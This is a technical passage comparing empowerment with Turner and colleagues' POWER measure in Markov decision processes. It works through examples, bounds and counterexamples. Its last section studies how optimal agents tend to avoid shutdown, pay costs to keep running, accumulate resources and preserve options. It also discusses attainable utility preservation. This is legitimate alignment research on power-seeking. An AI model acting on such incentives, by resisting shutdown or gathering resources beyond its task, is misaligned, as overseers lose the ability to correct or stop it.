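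The proportionality to empowerment also depends on the scale of the goals, because it assumes that an agent with twice as many switches has twice as much at stake. If an agent cared about the average reward per switch instead of the total, its best result would be 2/3 and a random choice would give 1/2, however many switches it had, so additional switches would be worth nothing.

Heitzig and Potham include the logarithm in their definition of power, whereas in the switch example it results from adding up ordinary rewards. They define the power of someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals as log2 k bits. For six switches, one goal for each complete setting gives 64 goals and a power of 6 bits. If the list contained only goals about a single switch, it would have 12 entries and give a power of 3.58 bits.

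### A reward guarantee from information

These examples show that empowerment cannot determine average optimal value without some assumption about goals. Ji and colleagues ask how much empowerment can guarantee about that value. In their version, the agent chooses among *skills*, which are complete policies that can react to events. The process stops with probability 1 − γ at the start and after each step. Empowerment is the most information that the choice of skill can carry about the state where the process stops.

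For a doorway to N terminal states, this version gives γ log2 N bits, because with probability 1 − γ the process stops in the doorway, before the agent's choice has any effect. If γ is 0.9, the three doorways score 0, 1.8 and 5.4 bits, in the same order as before. Other deterministic environments may have no such simple formula, because different skills can pass through some of the same states.

Ji and colleagues prove that their quantity, empowerment, can be interpreted as a radius. Each skill produces a probability distribution over stopping states, and empowerment is the smallest possible distance from a central distribution to the farthest of these. Distance is measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is how much one distribution differs from another. For a doorway with N terminal states, the central distribution gives each of these states the same probability, and each skill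 that heads straight for one of them is γ log2 N bits away.

Another of their theorems relates empowerment to the number of attempts needed to reach a particular terminal state. An agent that picks a skill at random for each attempt needs N times as many attempts to reach that state as one that always uses the right skill. The logarithm of that ratio is log2 N. Both results hold in the deterministic case, where they restate the count of reachable states.

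The theorem about reward uses normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0, drawn independently for each state. In the simplest version, their variance equals the number of states. Let I be the information that the choice of skill carries about the stopping state, and let J be the average reward, at that state, of the skill that is best for a randomly drawn goal. Then

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

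where I is in natural units rather than bits. Each bit guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34.

The proof compares the best skill with any particular skill and with the average over all skills. The best skill is at least as good as the better of these two. Because rewards have a mean of 0, the expected value of the better one is half the expected absolute difference between them. This difference grows with the distance between the skill's distribution and the average distribution. The rest of the proof shows that I is at most c times the typical distance.

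The variance of each state's reward grows with the number of states so that splitting states does not change the result. If a modeller splits every state into two and each skill spends equal time in both halves, the mean of the two rewards has half the variance of either one. Because the split doubles the number of states, it also doubles the variance of each reward, which cancels the halving.

### How tight the guarantee is

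Ji and colleagues tested the bound in a deterministic environment with K actions, each leading to its own terminal state. They counted only the terminal states and found that the bound loosens as K grows. J can be calculated directly because the agent takes the best of K normal rewards with variance K.

| Terminal states K | Information (bits) | Guaranteed average reward | Actual average reward J | Guaranteed share |
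|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 43% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 | 33% |
| 64 | 6 | 2.06 | 18.7 | 11% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.44 | 104 | 3% |

Much of the growth in J comes from the rising variance. If the variance were 1 for every K, J would rise only from 0.56 for two states to 3.25 for 1,024. The guarantee would peak at seven states and then shrink, even though the actual value would keep rising. The theorem applies to deterministic environments, but for a set of terminal states one step away, the exact best-of-N value is far more informative.

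The bound is more useful for comparing degrees of control. In another experiment, with four actions and four terminal states, Ji and colleagues varied how reliably each action reached its own target state. The bound became tighter as the actions became more reliable.

### Reversals that need noise

Ji and colleagues compare two starting states to show that their bound does not rank states. Two skills lead reliably to two different outcomes from the first state, while three skills lead less reliably to three outcomes from the second. Each of the three skills reaches its own target with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. The state with two outcomes provides 1 bit of information and the state with three provides 0.57 bits, but the best skill's average reward is 0.80 with two outcomes and 0.95 with three.

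These rewards depend on the rule that ties variance to the number of outcomes, which gives a variance of 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. With a variance of 1 in both, the averages would be 0.564 and 0.550, and the start with two outcomes would score higher on both measures. But the reversal can also occur at equal variance. If the three skills hit their targets 80% of the time, the start with three outcomes has the higher average reward (0.59 against 0.56) but still provides only 0.66 bits.

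This example depends on noise. If all the skills were reliable, three outcomes would provide log2 3 = 1.58 bits and score higher on both measures.

A simulation by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggests that noise often makes empowerment and average optimal value rank states differently. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each. Every starting state offered eight actions with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and each goal was to reach one particular outcome. They ranked the starting states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the average chance of attaining a goal. That chance equals the average optimal value, because each goal is worth 1 if attained and 0 otherwise. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58 (Kendall's τ), which means they ordered about 79% of pairs the same way. If the actions were deterministic, both scores would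 depend only on how many outcomes were reachable, so the rankings would be identical.

### Reversals that survive without noise

The guarantee also requires the rewards to vary equally in every direction. Ji and colleagues prove that when normally distributed rewards are correlated or have unequal variances, the bound shrinks in proportion to the smallest standard deviation among equally scaled combinations of the rewards. If one such combination never varies, the bound is zero.

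They then show that the actual benefit can also be zero. In their example, a deterministic environment has K skills that lead to K terminal states, so empowerment is γ log2 K bits and grows without bound as K increases. They choose a reward distribution that varies only in ways that make no difference between skills, which here means that all the terminal states must have the same reward. This is the example of the 100 states with a shared draw, but with normal rewards instead of uniform ones. With such a distribution, the 64-state doorway has 5.4 bits of empowerment when γ is 0.9, but there is no benefit from choosing.

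Another result covers states that are close together in a continuous space. Suppose the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. If all K terminal states lie within a distance ε of some point, the returns from any two skills differ by at most 2γε. Ji and colleagues show that the information can still be γ log2 K bits, and that it has no limit if there are infinitely many states. For example, if the 100 resting places lie within 1 centimetre of a point and rewards change by at most 1 per metre, the best place is at most 0.02 better than the worst.

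This problem also arises in deterministic environments. The noise that Jung and colleagues add to continuous positions reduces it, but someone still has to choose the amount of noise, and that choice determines how far apart two outcomes must be for the difference to increase empowerment.

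## Time horizons, cycles and states the agent cannot stay in

Empowerment and average optimal value rank states identically when an agent collects reward only once, in the state it reaches after n steps. In a Markov decision process, however, the agent collects reward at every step, so average optimal value also depends on which states the agent passes through and whether it can stay where it arrives. Because an n-step count includes neither factor, the two measures can rank states in opposite orders even when the environment is deterministic and rewards are independent and uniform.

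### Choosing how far to look ahead

Suppose an agent in state A can step directly into either of two terminal states. An agent in state B must first spend one step in a passage and can then step into any of three terminal states. With n = 1, A has 1 bit of empowerment and B has 0. With n ≥ 2, A still has 1 bit, but B has log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

POWER depends on γ in a similar way. A has a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. B collects the passage's reward first, so its POWER is

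(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4.

Turner and colleagues calculate that B's average optimal value is higher than A's when γ is above 2/3.

They object to empowerment partly because n is chosen arbitrarily, without regard to the agent's discount rate, whereas γ is part of the decision problem. This is a good reason to prefer γ if the observer knows it, but an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals may not know γ either.

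Both settings also become uninformative at their extremes. Salge and colleagues note that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent on an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, an agent in the 10 × 10 maze can reach any cell from any other, so all cells score log2 100, or 6.64 bits.

POWER behaves similarly. As γ approaches 0, only the next step counts. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* proves that, in this limit, the action that maximises POWER in a deterministic environment leads to a state with the most possible next states. The same action also maximises one-step empowerment. As γ approaches 1, the time needed to cross the maze stops mattering, and the POWER of every cell approaches 100/101.

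### Counts that never settle

The count may never settle on a final value as the horizon grows. One example is a hub connected to four side rooms, where the agent must move at every step and can leave a side room only by returning to the hub. Starting from the hub, it can be in any of the four side rooms after an odd number of steps, but only in the hub after an even number. Its empowerment therefore alternates between 2 bits and 0.

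In an appendix, Turner and colleagues use an alternating count like this one as their first counterexample to empowerment, because the count has no limit as n grows. They prove that POWER varies continuously with γ all the way to 1, so it does have a limit as γ approaches 1. In the hub example, a farsighted agent spends half its time in the best of the four rooms and half in the hub, so its POWER approaches (4/5 + 1/2)/2 = 0.65.

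In a more complicated example from the thesis, the number of reachable states repeats every five steps in the order 1, 3, 2, 1, 1. Empowerment cycles through 0, 1.58, 1, 0 and 0 bits, while POWER with uniform rewards approaches the average of the five best-of-N values, which is 7/12.

The maze and open grid of Klyubin and colleagues avoid this problem because doing nothing is one of the actions. After n + 1 steps, an agent that can always wait can be anywhere it could have been after n. If we let the agent wait in the hub, its empowerment becomes log2 5, or 2.32 bits, for every n. POWER changes much less. The agent can now stay in the hub on steps when it would otherwise be in a side room, so waiting adds exactly as much POWER as a fifth room would, and the limit rises from 0.65 to 0.667.

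POWER also changes less between neighbouring states. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by less than (1 − γ)/γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, this limit is about 0.11. One-step empowerment has no such limit. If an agent in a hub can wait there or enter any of 63 side rooms, the hub has 6 bits of empowerment. Each side room has 0 bits if the agent can only return to the hub from it.

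### Equal counts, different routes

The appendix's other counterexample compares two states that have equal empowerment at every n but give the agent different amounts of control over its route. Two ferry ports have the same property. At each port, the agent boards a red or blue ferry, spends one step on board, and then stays for good on an east or west island. From the first port, the red ferry goes only to the east island and the blue ferry only to the west. From the second port, the agent can take either ferry to either island.

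Both ports lead to two states after one step (the ferries) and two states after two or more steps (the islands), so both have 1 bit at every horizon. But if the reward is 1 on the red ferry, 1 on the west island and 0 everywhere else, the agent can collect both rewards from the second port but only one from the first.

At the second port, the agent takes the better ferry and then goes to the better island, so its POWER is 2/3 at every γ. At the first port, it has to choose between two fixed combinations, each worth

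(1 − γ) × ferry reward + γ × island reward.

The better combination averages 37/60, or about 0.617, when γ is 0.5, and 0.651 when γ is 0.9. The difference between the ports vanishes as γ approaches 1, because the single step on the ferry then has almost no weight. Turner and colleagues prove for their own pair of states that the one with more control has strictly higher POWER at every γ between 0 and 1, for any bounded, continuous i.i.d. rewards.

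Both counterexamples support their preference for POWER if the purpose is to measure how well an agent can achieve goals that depend on its whole future. If a goal depends only on where the agent is after n steps, the route has no value and the two ports are equivalent. They also concede in the appendix that a version of empowerment that counts whole trajectories could handle these cases.

### Visiting a state and staying in it

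A farsighted agent's POWER depends on how it can divide its time in the long run. Turner and colleagues call each such division a *recurrent state distribution*, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state over an unlimited number of steps. An agent that settles in one state spends all its time there, and one that alternates between two states spends half its time in each. At γ = 1, the value of a policy is the average reward under its recurrent state distribution, and POWER is the expected value of the highest average reward the agent can achieve.

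Their main example includes two states that have the same empowerment. From the first, the agent can stay or move to a second state from which it must return. From the other, it can stay or move to a second state and stay there. In each case the agent can reach two states at every n, so both starting states have 1 bit of empowerment.

Call the two rewards H and S, where H belongs to the state in which the agent starts. If the agent can stay in either state, it settles in the better one and averages 2/3. If the second state forces a return, the agent can be there at most every other step. It can earn H by staying put or (H + S)/2 by alternating. Alternating is better whenever S exceeds H, and the improvement is then half of S − H. This happens half the time, and the average excess when it does is 1/3, so POWER is

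1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 7/12, or about 0.583.

So far the two measures do not contradict each other, because empowerment gives a tie. Adding more side rooms produces a reversal. Suppose the agent can stay in a hub with m side rooms, each of which forces it to return to the hub. The agent can be in any of m + 1 states after any number of steps, so empowerment is log2(m + 1) bits at every horizon.

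Let M be the highest reward among the side rooms. A farsighted agent either stays in the hub, for an average of H, or alternates between the hub and the best side room, for an average of (H + M)/2. The larger of these two values is

max(H, (H + M)/2) = ½H + ½max(H, M).

H averages 1/2. The term max(H, M) is the best of m + 1 independent draws, which averages (m + 1)/(m + 2). Therefore

POWER = 1/4 + (m + 1)/(2(m + 2)) = 3/4 − 1/(2(m + 2)).

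With three side rooms, the hub has 2 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.65. A pair of connected states that the agent can stay in has only 1 bit of empowerment but a higher POWER, 0.667. A farsighted agent choosing between the hub and such a pair would do better with the pair for about 54% of reward functions.

With four side rooms, the hub has the same POWER as the pair, and with five it has more. But however many side rooms it has, its POWER stays below 3/4, which is the POWER of three connected states that the agent can stay in.

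| Side rooms m | Empowerment of the hub (bits) | POWER of the hub as γ approaches 1 | γ above which three stayable states (1.58 bits) have more POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.583 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.650 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 6 | 0.742 | 0.94 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 0.7495 | 0.996 |

The last column follows from the formula for any γ. The agent enters the side room first, so that room has slightly more than half the weight:

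POWER = (best-of-(m+1) value + γ × average reward)/(1 + γ).

With γ close to 0, only the next step matters, and the POWER of a hub with m side rooms is close to the expected best of m+1 random rewards. For three side rooms, this is about 0.8. That hub falls below the pair of stayable states only when γ exceeds 0.8. A hub with very many side rooms falls below three stayable states only when γ is extremely close to 1.

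The hub with 63 side rooms has the same POWER as an even chance of 64 reachable states or 1, since both give (64/65 + 1/2)/2, or 0.742. The gamble gives the agent either a wide choice or none, whereas in the hub it has a wide choice at one step and must return at the next. These returns limit POWER to 3/4 under uniform rewards, because the agent receives at most 1 on half the steps and the hub's reward, which averages 1/2, on the other half.

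This ceiling depends on the reward distribution. If each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, a hub's average approaches 0.5005 as the number of side rooms grows. An agent then needs at least 694 states it can stay in to be sure of a higher average than any hub gives.

The reversal also occurs with Gumbel rewards, even though their best-of values grow exactly like empowerment. In units where the best-of-N value is log2 N, the average reward is 0, so a farsighted agent in a hub with m side rooms averages half of log2(m + 1). A hub with two side rooms scores 0.79 and a pair of stayable states scores 1, although the hub has more empowerment. In general, a hub from which N states are reachable is worth as much as √N stayable states under Gumbel rewards.

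### Why counting cycles is not enough

Like empowerment, a count of useful recurrent state distributions ranks the hub with three side rooms above the pair of stayable states, even though the pair has more POWER. A distribution is useful here if it is the best one for some reward function. The hub has four, because the agent can stay in the hub or alternate between it and any one of the three rooms. The pair has only two, because alternating between its states is never strictly better than staying in the better one.

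Turner and colleagues prove that one state has at least as much POWER as another at γ = 1 if the first state's recurrent distributions include a relabelled copy of all the useful ones available from the second. This condition is more demanding than comparing how many recurrent distributions each state has. When it is met, the POWER inequality holds for i.i.d. rewards, and for other reward distributions it holds in most of the versions made by swapping rewards between states.

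The theorem covers a hub with one side room. An agent with two connected stayable states can copy both of that hub's options by staying in one state or alternating between the two, and it can also stay in the second state. With three side rooms, neither set of options contains a copy of the other. The pair's three distributions are too few to copy the hub's four, and the hub has only one stayable state. The theorem therefore gives no ranking, and we have to calculate the averages.

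The hub scores low because its options overlap. Each alternating policy spends half its time in the same state, so the average rewards of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, even though the rewards of individual states are independent. The structure of the environment therefore lowers the hub's score in the same way that correlated rewards among similar states lowered the value of a large set in the previous section.

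### Counting whole trajectories

As a repair, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the channel capacity from the agent's actions to the trajectories it can produce with *stationary policies*, which take the same action every time the agent is in the same state. In a deterministic environment, this capacity is the logarithm of the number of different trajectories. That number is finite even if the trajectories go on forever, because a finite environment has only finitely many stationary policies.

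This version handles both of the appendix's counterexamples. The hub with four side rooms and no waiting allows four trajectories, one for each room, so its value stays at 2 bits. The first ferry port allows two trajectories (1 bit) and the second allows four (2 bits).

Counting trajectories also separates the two states that tied at 1 bit. An agent that can visit its second state but not stay there has two trajectories: it can stay in the first state or alternate between the two. An agent that can stay in either state has a third, because it can also move once and settle. Taking logarithms gives 1 bit and 1.58 bits, which ranks the two states in the same order as POWER.

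Even with the repair, the hub with three side rooms still ranks above the pair of stayable states. The hub allows four trajectories, or 2 bits, while the pair allows three, or 1.58 bits. The count treats two trajectories as distinct no matter how much time they spend in the same states.

Without the restriction to stationary policies, the number of trajectories also depends on the horizon. In three steps, the agent can follow 19 trajectories from the hub and 8 from the pair, so the hub still has more. On an open grid, every sequence of moves produces a different trajectory, so the count is the same from every cell, as it was for the agent that senses all its past actions.

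### An upper bound that uses every horizon

Empowerment still constrains POWER if we use it at all horizons at once. The upper bound U from the thesis is a weighted average of the best-of-N values for every future step. In a deterministic environment, N at step t is 2 to the power of the t-step empowerment E_t, so

U = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^(t−1) × (best-of-2^(E_t) value),

where the sum runs over all t from 1 upwards.

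POWER equals U at states that the thesis calls *time-uniform*. A state is time-uniform if, at every later step, either all the states the agent could be in lead to the same next states, or they all lead only to themselves. The agent then loses nothing by always moving to the best available state, because its choice does not change what it can do next. The thesis also states that the best trajectory from a time-uniform state does not depend on γ.

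The second ferry port is time-uniform because both ferries go to both islands. In the first port, which is not time-uniform, the agent may have to give up a better ferry to reach a better island. The bound U is 2/3 for both ports because it depends only on the counts. At γ = 0.5, the first port's POWER is 0.617, which is 0.05 below the bound.

The hub with four side rooms and no waiting is also time-uniform, so U gives its POWER exactly, even though its empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows. If the agent can wait, the hub is not time-uniform, because the agent's options at the next step depend on whether it waited or entered a room. With three side rooms and waiting allowed, U is 0.8 at every γ, while POWER falls to 0.65 as γ approaches 1. As the number of rooms grows, U approaches 1, but the POWER of a farsighted agent stays below 3/4.

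When this bound is too loose to be useful, one can estimate POWER by sampling. The thesis proposes drawing random reward functions, solving for the best policy under each one, and averaging the results. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its error bound implies that about 18,450 draws are enough to come within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. A larger environment doesn't require more draws, but solving for each policy takes longer.

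### Lower bounds and a missing condition

A guarantee in the other direction is harder to obtain. The thesis offers two lower bounds and labels both as conjectures. The first concerns states that the agent can reach in exactly t steps and at no other time. If there are K of these, the conjecture is that

POWER ≥ (1 − w) × average reward + w × (best-of-K value), with w = (1 − γ)γ^(t−1).

The weight w is the share of POWER that comes from step t.

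The thesis doesn't prove this conjecture, but the argument for i.i.d. rewards is short. An agent can look up which of the K states has the highest reward and follow a route that reaches it at step t. At every other step, the agent is outside those K states. The rewards at those other steps are independent of the rewards that determined its choice, so they still average E[X]. An optimal agent does at least as well.

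The bound is exact in one of the thesis's examples, where the agent chooses between two states, spends one step there, and then must enter a single terminal state. With uniform rewards, POWER is (1 − γ) × 2/3 + γ × 1/2. But the bound applies only if the agent can reach the K states at no other time. This excludes every state the agent can stay in, since an agent that can be there after t steps can also be there after t + 1.

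The second conjecture replaces K with 2^(E_t), the number of all states reachable in t steps, and takes the best bound over all values of t. It applies to deterministic environments that contain a terminal state. The thesis then gives a paragraph headed as a proof, which converts empowerment into a count and applies the first conjecture. This argument has gaps because the thesis does not prove the first conjecture, and the argument drops that conjecture's condition that the states are reachable at only one time.

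The missing condition matters. In another example from the same part of the thesis, the agent can enter either of two states, but each then forces it into the other, so it alternates between them forever. It always has 1 bit of empowerment. If it enters the better state first, it must enter the worse one next, so its POWER is

(best-of-2 value + γ × worst-of-2 value)/(1 + γ).

With uniform rewards and γ at 0.5, this is (2/3 + 1/6)/1.5, or about 0.556. The conjectured lower bound is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.583. Adding a terminal state that the agent cannot reach from its starting point satisfies the conjecture's remaining condition without changing either number. The conjecture as stated is therefore false, and in this example it fails at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

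The failure occurs because the agent here has to spend its next step in the state it didn't pick. If it picked the better of the two states, the other has a lower than average reward.

In a larger version of the same example, the two measures differ even more than they do at the hub. Suppose an agent can board a one-way loop at any of 64 stations and must then move forward one station at every step. After any number of steps, it could be at any of the 64 stations, depending on where it boarded, so it has 6 bits of empowerment at every horizon. Counting its 64 trajectories also gives 6 bits. In the long run, though, it spends equal time at every station wherever it boards, so as γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to the average reward of 1/2, the same as at the shutdown doorway.

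For a farsighted agent, no amount of empowerment guarantees more than the average reward. But an agent that can reach K stayable states can settle in the best one, so its POWER as γ approaches 1 is at least the best-of-K value. The loop has no stayable states, and the hub has one, which guarantees only 1/2. The rest of the hub's POWER comes from states the agent can visit but has to leave.

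## What each measure predicts about shutdown, resources and irreversible choices

We can predict behaviour from either measure only if we specify what the agent is trying to do. An *empowerment maximiser* and a *POWER maximiser* each move to the state that scores highest on their measure, while a *random-goal agent* optimises a single reward function drawn at random. Unless stated otherwise, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the random-goal agent is farsighted.

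### Avoiding shutdown

Suppose an agent at a fork can go to a doorway that leads only to shutdown, or to one that leads to N other terminal states. The N-state doorway has log2 N more bits of empowerment, an advantage that grows without limit. Its advantage in POWER is

N/(N+1) − 1/2 = (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)),

which always stays below 1/2. With 64 states the advantage is 6 bits or 0.485, and with 1,024 it is 10 bits or 0.499.

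Both maximisers avoid shutdown whenever N is at least 2. A random-goal agent goes to the terminal state with the highest reward, and each of the N + 1 terminal states, including shutdown, is equally likely to be that state. The agent therefore goes straight to shutdown with probability 1/(N + 1) and avoids it with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% when N = 4 and 98.5% when N = 64.

This probability is the same for every continuous reward distribution. Under uniform rewards it also equals the best-of-N value, because a uniform reward for shutdown falls below any level x with probability x. Under Gumbel rewards the probability is unchanged, but the gain in value keeps growing as log N.

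The probability that a random-goal agent avoids shutdown depends on the discount rate γ, although the POWER of the two doorways does not. If γ is close to 0, the agent picks whichever doorway has the higher reward, so it avoids shutdown half the time. With 64 states behind the other doorway, the probability rises to about 83% when γ is 0.5 and 97% when γ is 0.9. A POWER maximiser chooses the 64-state doorway in all these cases.

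### What an agent would pay to stay on

The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown does not measure how much an agent would give up to avoid it. Suppose staying on lowers every reward behind the N-state doorway by c, perhaps because the agent has to keep resisting attempts to turn it off.

The cost does not change the number of reachable states, so an empowerment maximiser ignores it. A POWER maximiser pays up to 0.485 to keep 64 states and up to 0.3 to keep 4. A random-goal agent pays up to the difference between its best alternative and the reward for shutdown, if that difference is positive. The average of this maximum payment over all goals is

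(N + 1)/(N + 2) − 1/2 = N/(2(N + 2)),

or 0.333 for 4 states and 0.485 for 64.

At a given cost c, the share of goals for which the agent still avoids shutdown is

1 − c − (1 − c^(N+1))/(N+1).

As N grows, this share approaches 1 − c instead of 1. With standard Gumbel rewards, the share is N/(N + e^c), which approaches 1 for any c. The table uses a cost of 0.5 for uniform rewards and 2.22 for Gumbel rewards, each about 1.73 standard deviations of a single reward.

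| States behind the other doorway | Share avoiding shutdown at no cost | Share at this cost, uniform rewards | Share at this cost, Gumbel rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 31% | 30% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 48% | 87% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 49.9% | 99% |

With uniform rewards, if staying on carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent accepts shutdown under more than half of all goals, no matter how many states it gives up. So when rewards are bounded, nearly all random goals favour staying on only if the penalty is close to zero. With Gumbel rewards, enough extra states can outweigh any fixed penalty.

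### A theorem about shutdown

Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown that does not assume independent rewards. Like their result about POWER, it takes any distribution over reward functions and counts the versions made by swapping rewards between states. It applies to any stayable state, such as shutdown, when the agent can reach that state and at least one other stayable state. At least as many versions make an optimal agent more likely to end up somewhere else as make it more likely to end up in that state. If the agent can reach a third stayable state, then for some distributions strictly more versions favour somewhere else.

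The result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future (γ = 1). It describes only where these agents end up, so a robot may still pass through the middle of a room, or even pause there, before settling somewhere else. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so one that will end up elsewhere must avoid terminal states entirely. Turner and colleagues use this to get from a theorem about stayable states to a conclusion about shutdown.

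"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player, as an example. It keeps the game's rules but replaces the score with an arbitrary reward function, and treats "game over" as a terminal state. Going left leads to immediate death, while other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes available. Optimal agents therefore tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

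For i.i.d. rewards, swapping rewards between states leaves the distribution unchanged, so there is only one version of it to count. The theorem then guarantees only that an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in shutdown. In the three-door example, symmetry gives a much stronger result: the agent ends up elsewhere with probability 68/69, or 98.6%. Similarly, if we take a single reward function that gives every state a different reward and swap its rewards in every possible way, shutdown is the best terminal state in exactly 1 of every 69 versions.

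Turner and colleagues also prove a result that holds for every discount rate, but it requires one branch of the environment to contain a copy of the other. The three-door example meets this condition, since we can match the shutdown doorway with the 64-state doorway and the shutdown state with any one of the 64. They describe this kind of condition as hard to satisfy in general. The theorem for γ = 1 applies to many more environments because it ignores everything that happens before the agent settles into a final state or cycle.

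### Gathering resources

Resources often increase the number of states an agent can reach. Suppose an agent starts with 1 reachable state and can double the number as often as it likes, with a penalty of 0.01 per doubling. To compare this penalty with bits, we need to choose how much a bit is worth. One choice is to make the first doubling worth 1/6 on both measures, so that every bit is worth 1/6.

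| Doubling | Gain in best-of value, uniform rewards | Gain in scaled empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.089 | 0.167 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.052 | 0.167 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.029 | 0.167 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.015 | 0.167 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.008 | 0.167 |

A POWER maximiser doubles its number of reachable states six times and stops at 64, because a seventh doubling would add less POWER than the penalty for making it. The empowerment maximiser never stops. If the penalty per doubling falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the POWER maximiser makes only three more doublings, reaching 512 states.

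The empowerment maximiser takes every doubling if the reward lost per doubling is below 1/6, and none if it is above 1/6. Its choices therefore depend heavily on the exchange rate between bits and reward. If we instead matched the two measures at the doubling from 64 to 128, each bit would be worth only 0.0076, and the empowerment maximiser would not take even the first doubling at a loss of 0.01. The definition of empowerment favours neither rate, because it does not specify how much reward a bit is worth.

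The reward distribution affects the POWER maximiser just as strongly. With Gumbel rewards, scaled so that the first doubling is again worth 1/6, the agent behaves exactly like the empowerment maximiser and never stops. With normal rewards on the same scale, each doubling adds less than the one before, but the decline is so slow that the agent stops only after about 300 doublings, when it can reach more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, an agent may therefore gather resources without any visible limit even if its gains from them are shrinking.

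A constant penalty per doubling suits resources that compound, such as invested money, or systems like the panel of switches. If the penalty is instead 0.01 for each extra state, the empowerment maximiser also stops adding states. When each bit is worth 1/6, it stops at 24 states, while the POWER maximiser stops at 9.

A random-goal agent that already knows its goal has a reason to seek more states only if one of them is better than the best it has. Doubling the number of states adds a new favourite for half of all goals, however many states there were before, but the improvement may be smaller than the reward given up to get it. If rewards are uniform and each doubling means giving up 0.01 of reward, the first doubling is worthwhile for 49% of goals, the doubling from 64 to 128 for about 26%, and the doubling from 1,024 to 2,048 for fewer than 1 in 50,000. With Gumbel rewards scaled as above,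 the figure is 49% at every size.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around them. These calculations support the conjecture only for agents that keep gaining more from each doubling of their reachable states than they lose by pursuing it. With the losses assumed here, a farsighted agent whose rewards are bounded and i.i.d. would have little reason to continue doubling once it could reach a few hundred states.

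### Losing options for good

Choices that permanently remove options have the opposite effect to gathering resources. Going from 64 states to 32 lowers empowerment by 1 bit and the best-of value by 0.015. Going from 2 states to 1 also lowers empowerment by 1 bit, but it lowers the best-of value by 0.167, about eleven times as much as going from 64 to 32.

If the states that disappear are unrelated to the agent's goal, each loss removes a random-goal agent's favourite state half the time. When the favourite is removed, the best reward the agent can reach falls by an average of 0.03 in the larger set and 0.33 in the smaller one. Counting only the goals that would oppose each loss would miss this difference, as empowerment does.

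The two measures also differ in how large a bonus would persuade an agent to give up half its options. Suppose an agent starts with 64 reachable states and receives a bonus of 0.03 for each halving it accepts. A POWER maximiser accepts two halvings, which lower its POWER by 0.015 and 0.029, and refuses the third, which would lower it by 0.052. It ends with 16 states. An empowerment maximiser that values a bit at 1/6 refuses every halving at this bonus, but would accept all six and end with a single state if the bonus were above 1/6. A POWER maximiser thus becomes less willing to give up options as it has fewer left.

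Reversible losses affect the two measures differently. Suppose an agent has to wait ten steps before it can choose among its 64 states. If n is 10 or less, empowerment falls from 6 bits to 0, as it would if the agent had lost the states permanently. If n is 11 or more, the delay doesn't change empowerment. With γ at 0.99, the delay lowers POWER from 0.985 to 0.938, while permanent confinement to one state would lower it to 0.5. POWER therefore falls less for a short delay than for a permanent loss, with no cut-off, whereas n-step empowerment does so only if n is longer than the delay.

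Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their theorem for every discount rate suggests that optimal agents tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would only remove options. "Tend" again refers to how many goals favour an action. For a robot with thousands of other options and uniform random goals, even a small saving in effort could outweigh the vase's average value.

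*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* uses a similar average to make agents more careful. Its method, *attainable utility preservation*, rewards an agent for a given task but penalises it for changing its ability to do various other tasks. In one motivating example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward, and correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment. In the thesis's experiments, agents with this penalty behaved cautiously and effectively even when the other tasks were random reward functions that carried no information about what the designers wanted.

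If those tasks had uniform i.i.d. rewards, a penalty proportional to the average change would be about eleven times as large for losing one state of two as for losing 32 of 64. A penalty measured in bits would be the same for both losses. The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from gathering more power than its task needs.

### When more options are a detour

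An agent that maximises POWER can choose differently from most agents with random goals. In the counterexample by Turner and colleagues, the state with more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3) is the optimal choice for only a third of reward functions.

This happens because the advantage is spread unevenly over goals. The state with more POWER has the other state's two long-run options plus one more. Its average advantage is 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12, all of which comes from the third of goals for which the extra option is best. For those goals, the agent gains 1/4 on average. For the rest, it gains nothing from the detour. Turner and colleagues say that POWER reflects the mean of optimal value, while the probability that an action is optimal behaves more like a median.

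A count of long-run options is misleading in the same way. Three options give 1.58 bits and two give 1 bit, so an agent that maximised this version of empowerment would also take the detour for every goal. Predictions of a random-goal agent's choice based on either measure would be wrong two times out of three.

The detour arises because the two states share long-run options, so it cannot arise in the same way at a fork where each branch leads to its own separate set of options, as with the three doors. Turner and colleagues prove that if one branch's set contains a copy of the other's, the larger branch tends to have more POWER and to be optimal at γ = 1. They consider such forks reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Their predictions are therefore more reliable when a choice closes off the alternatives than when the agent can later undo it.

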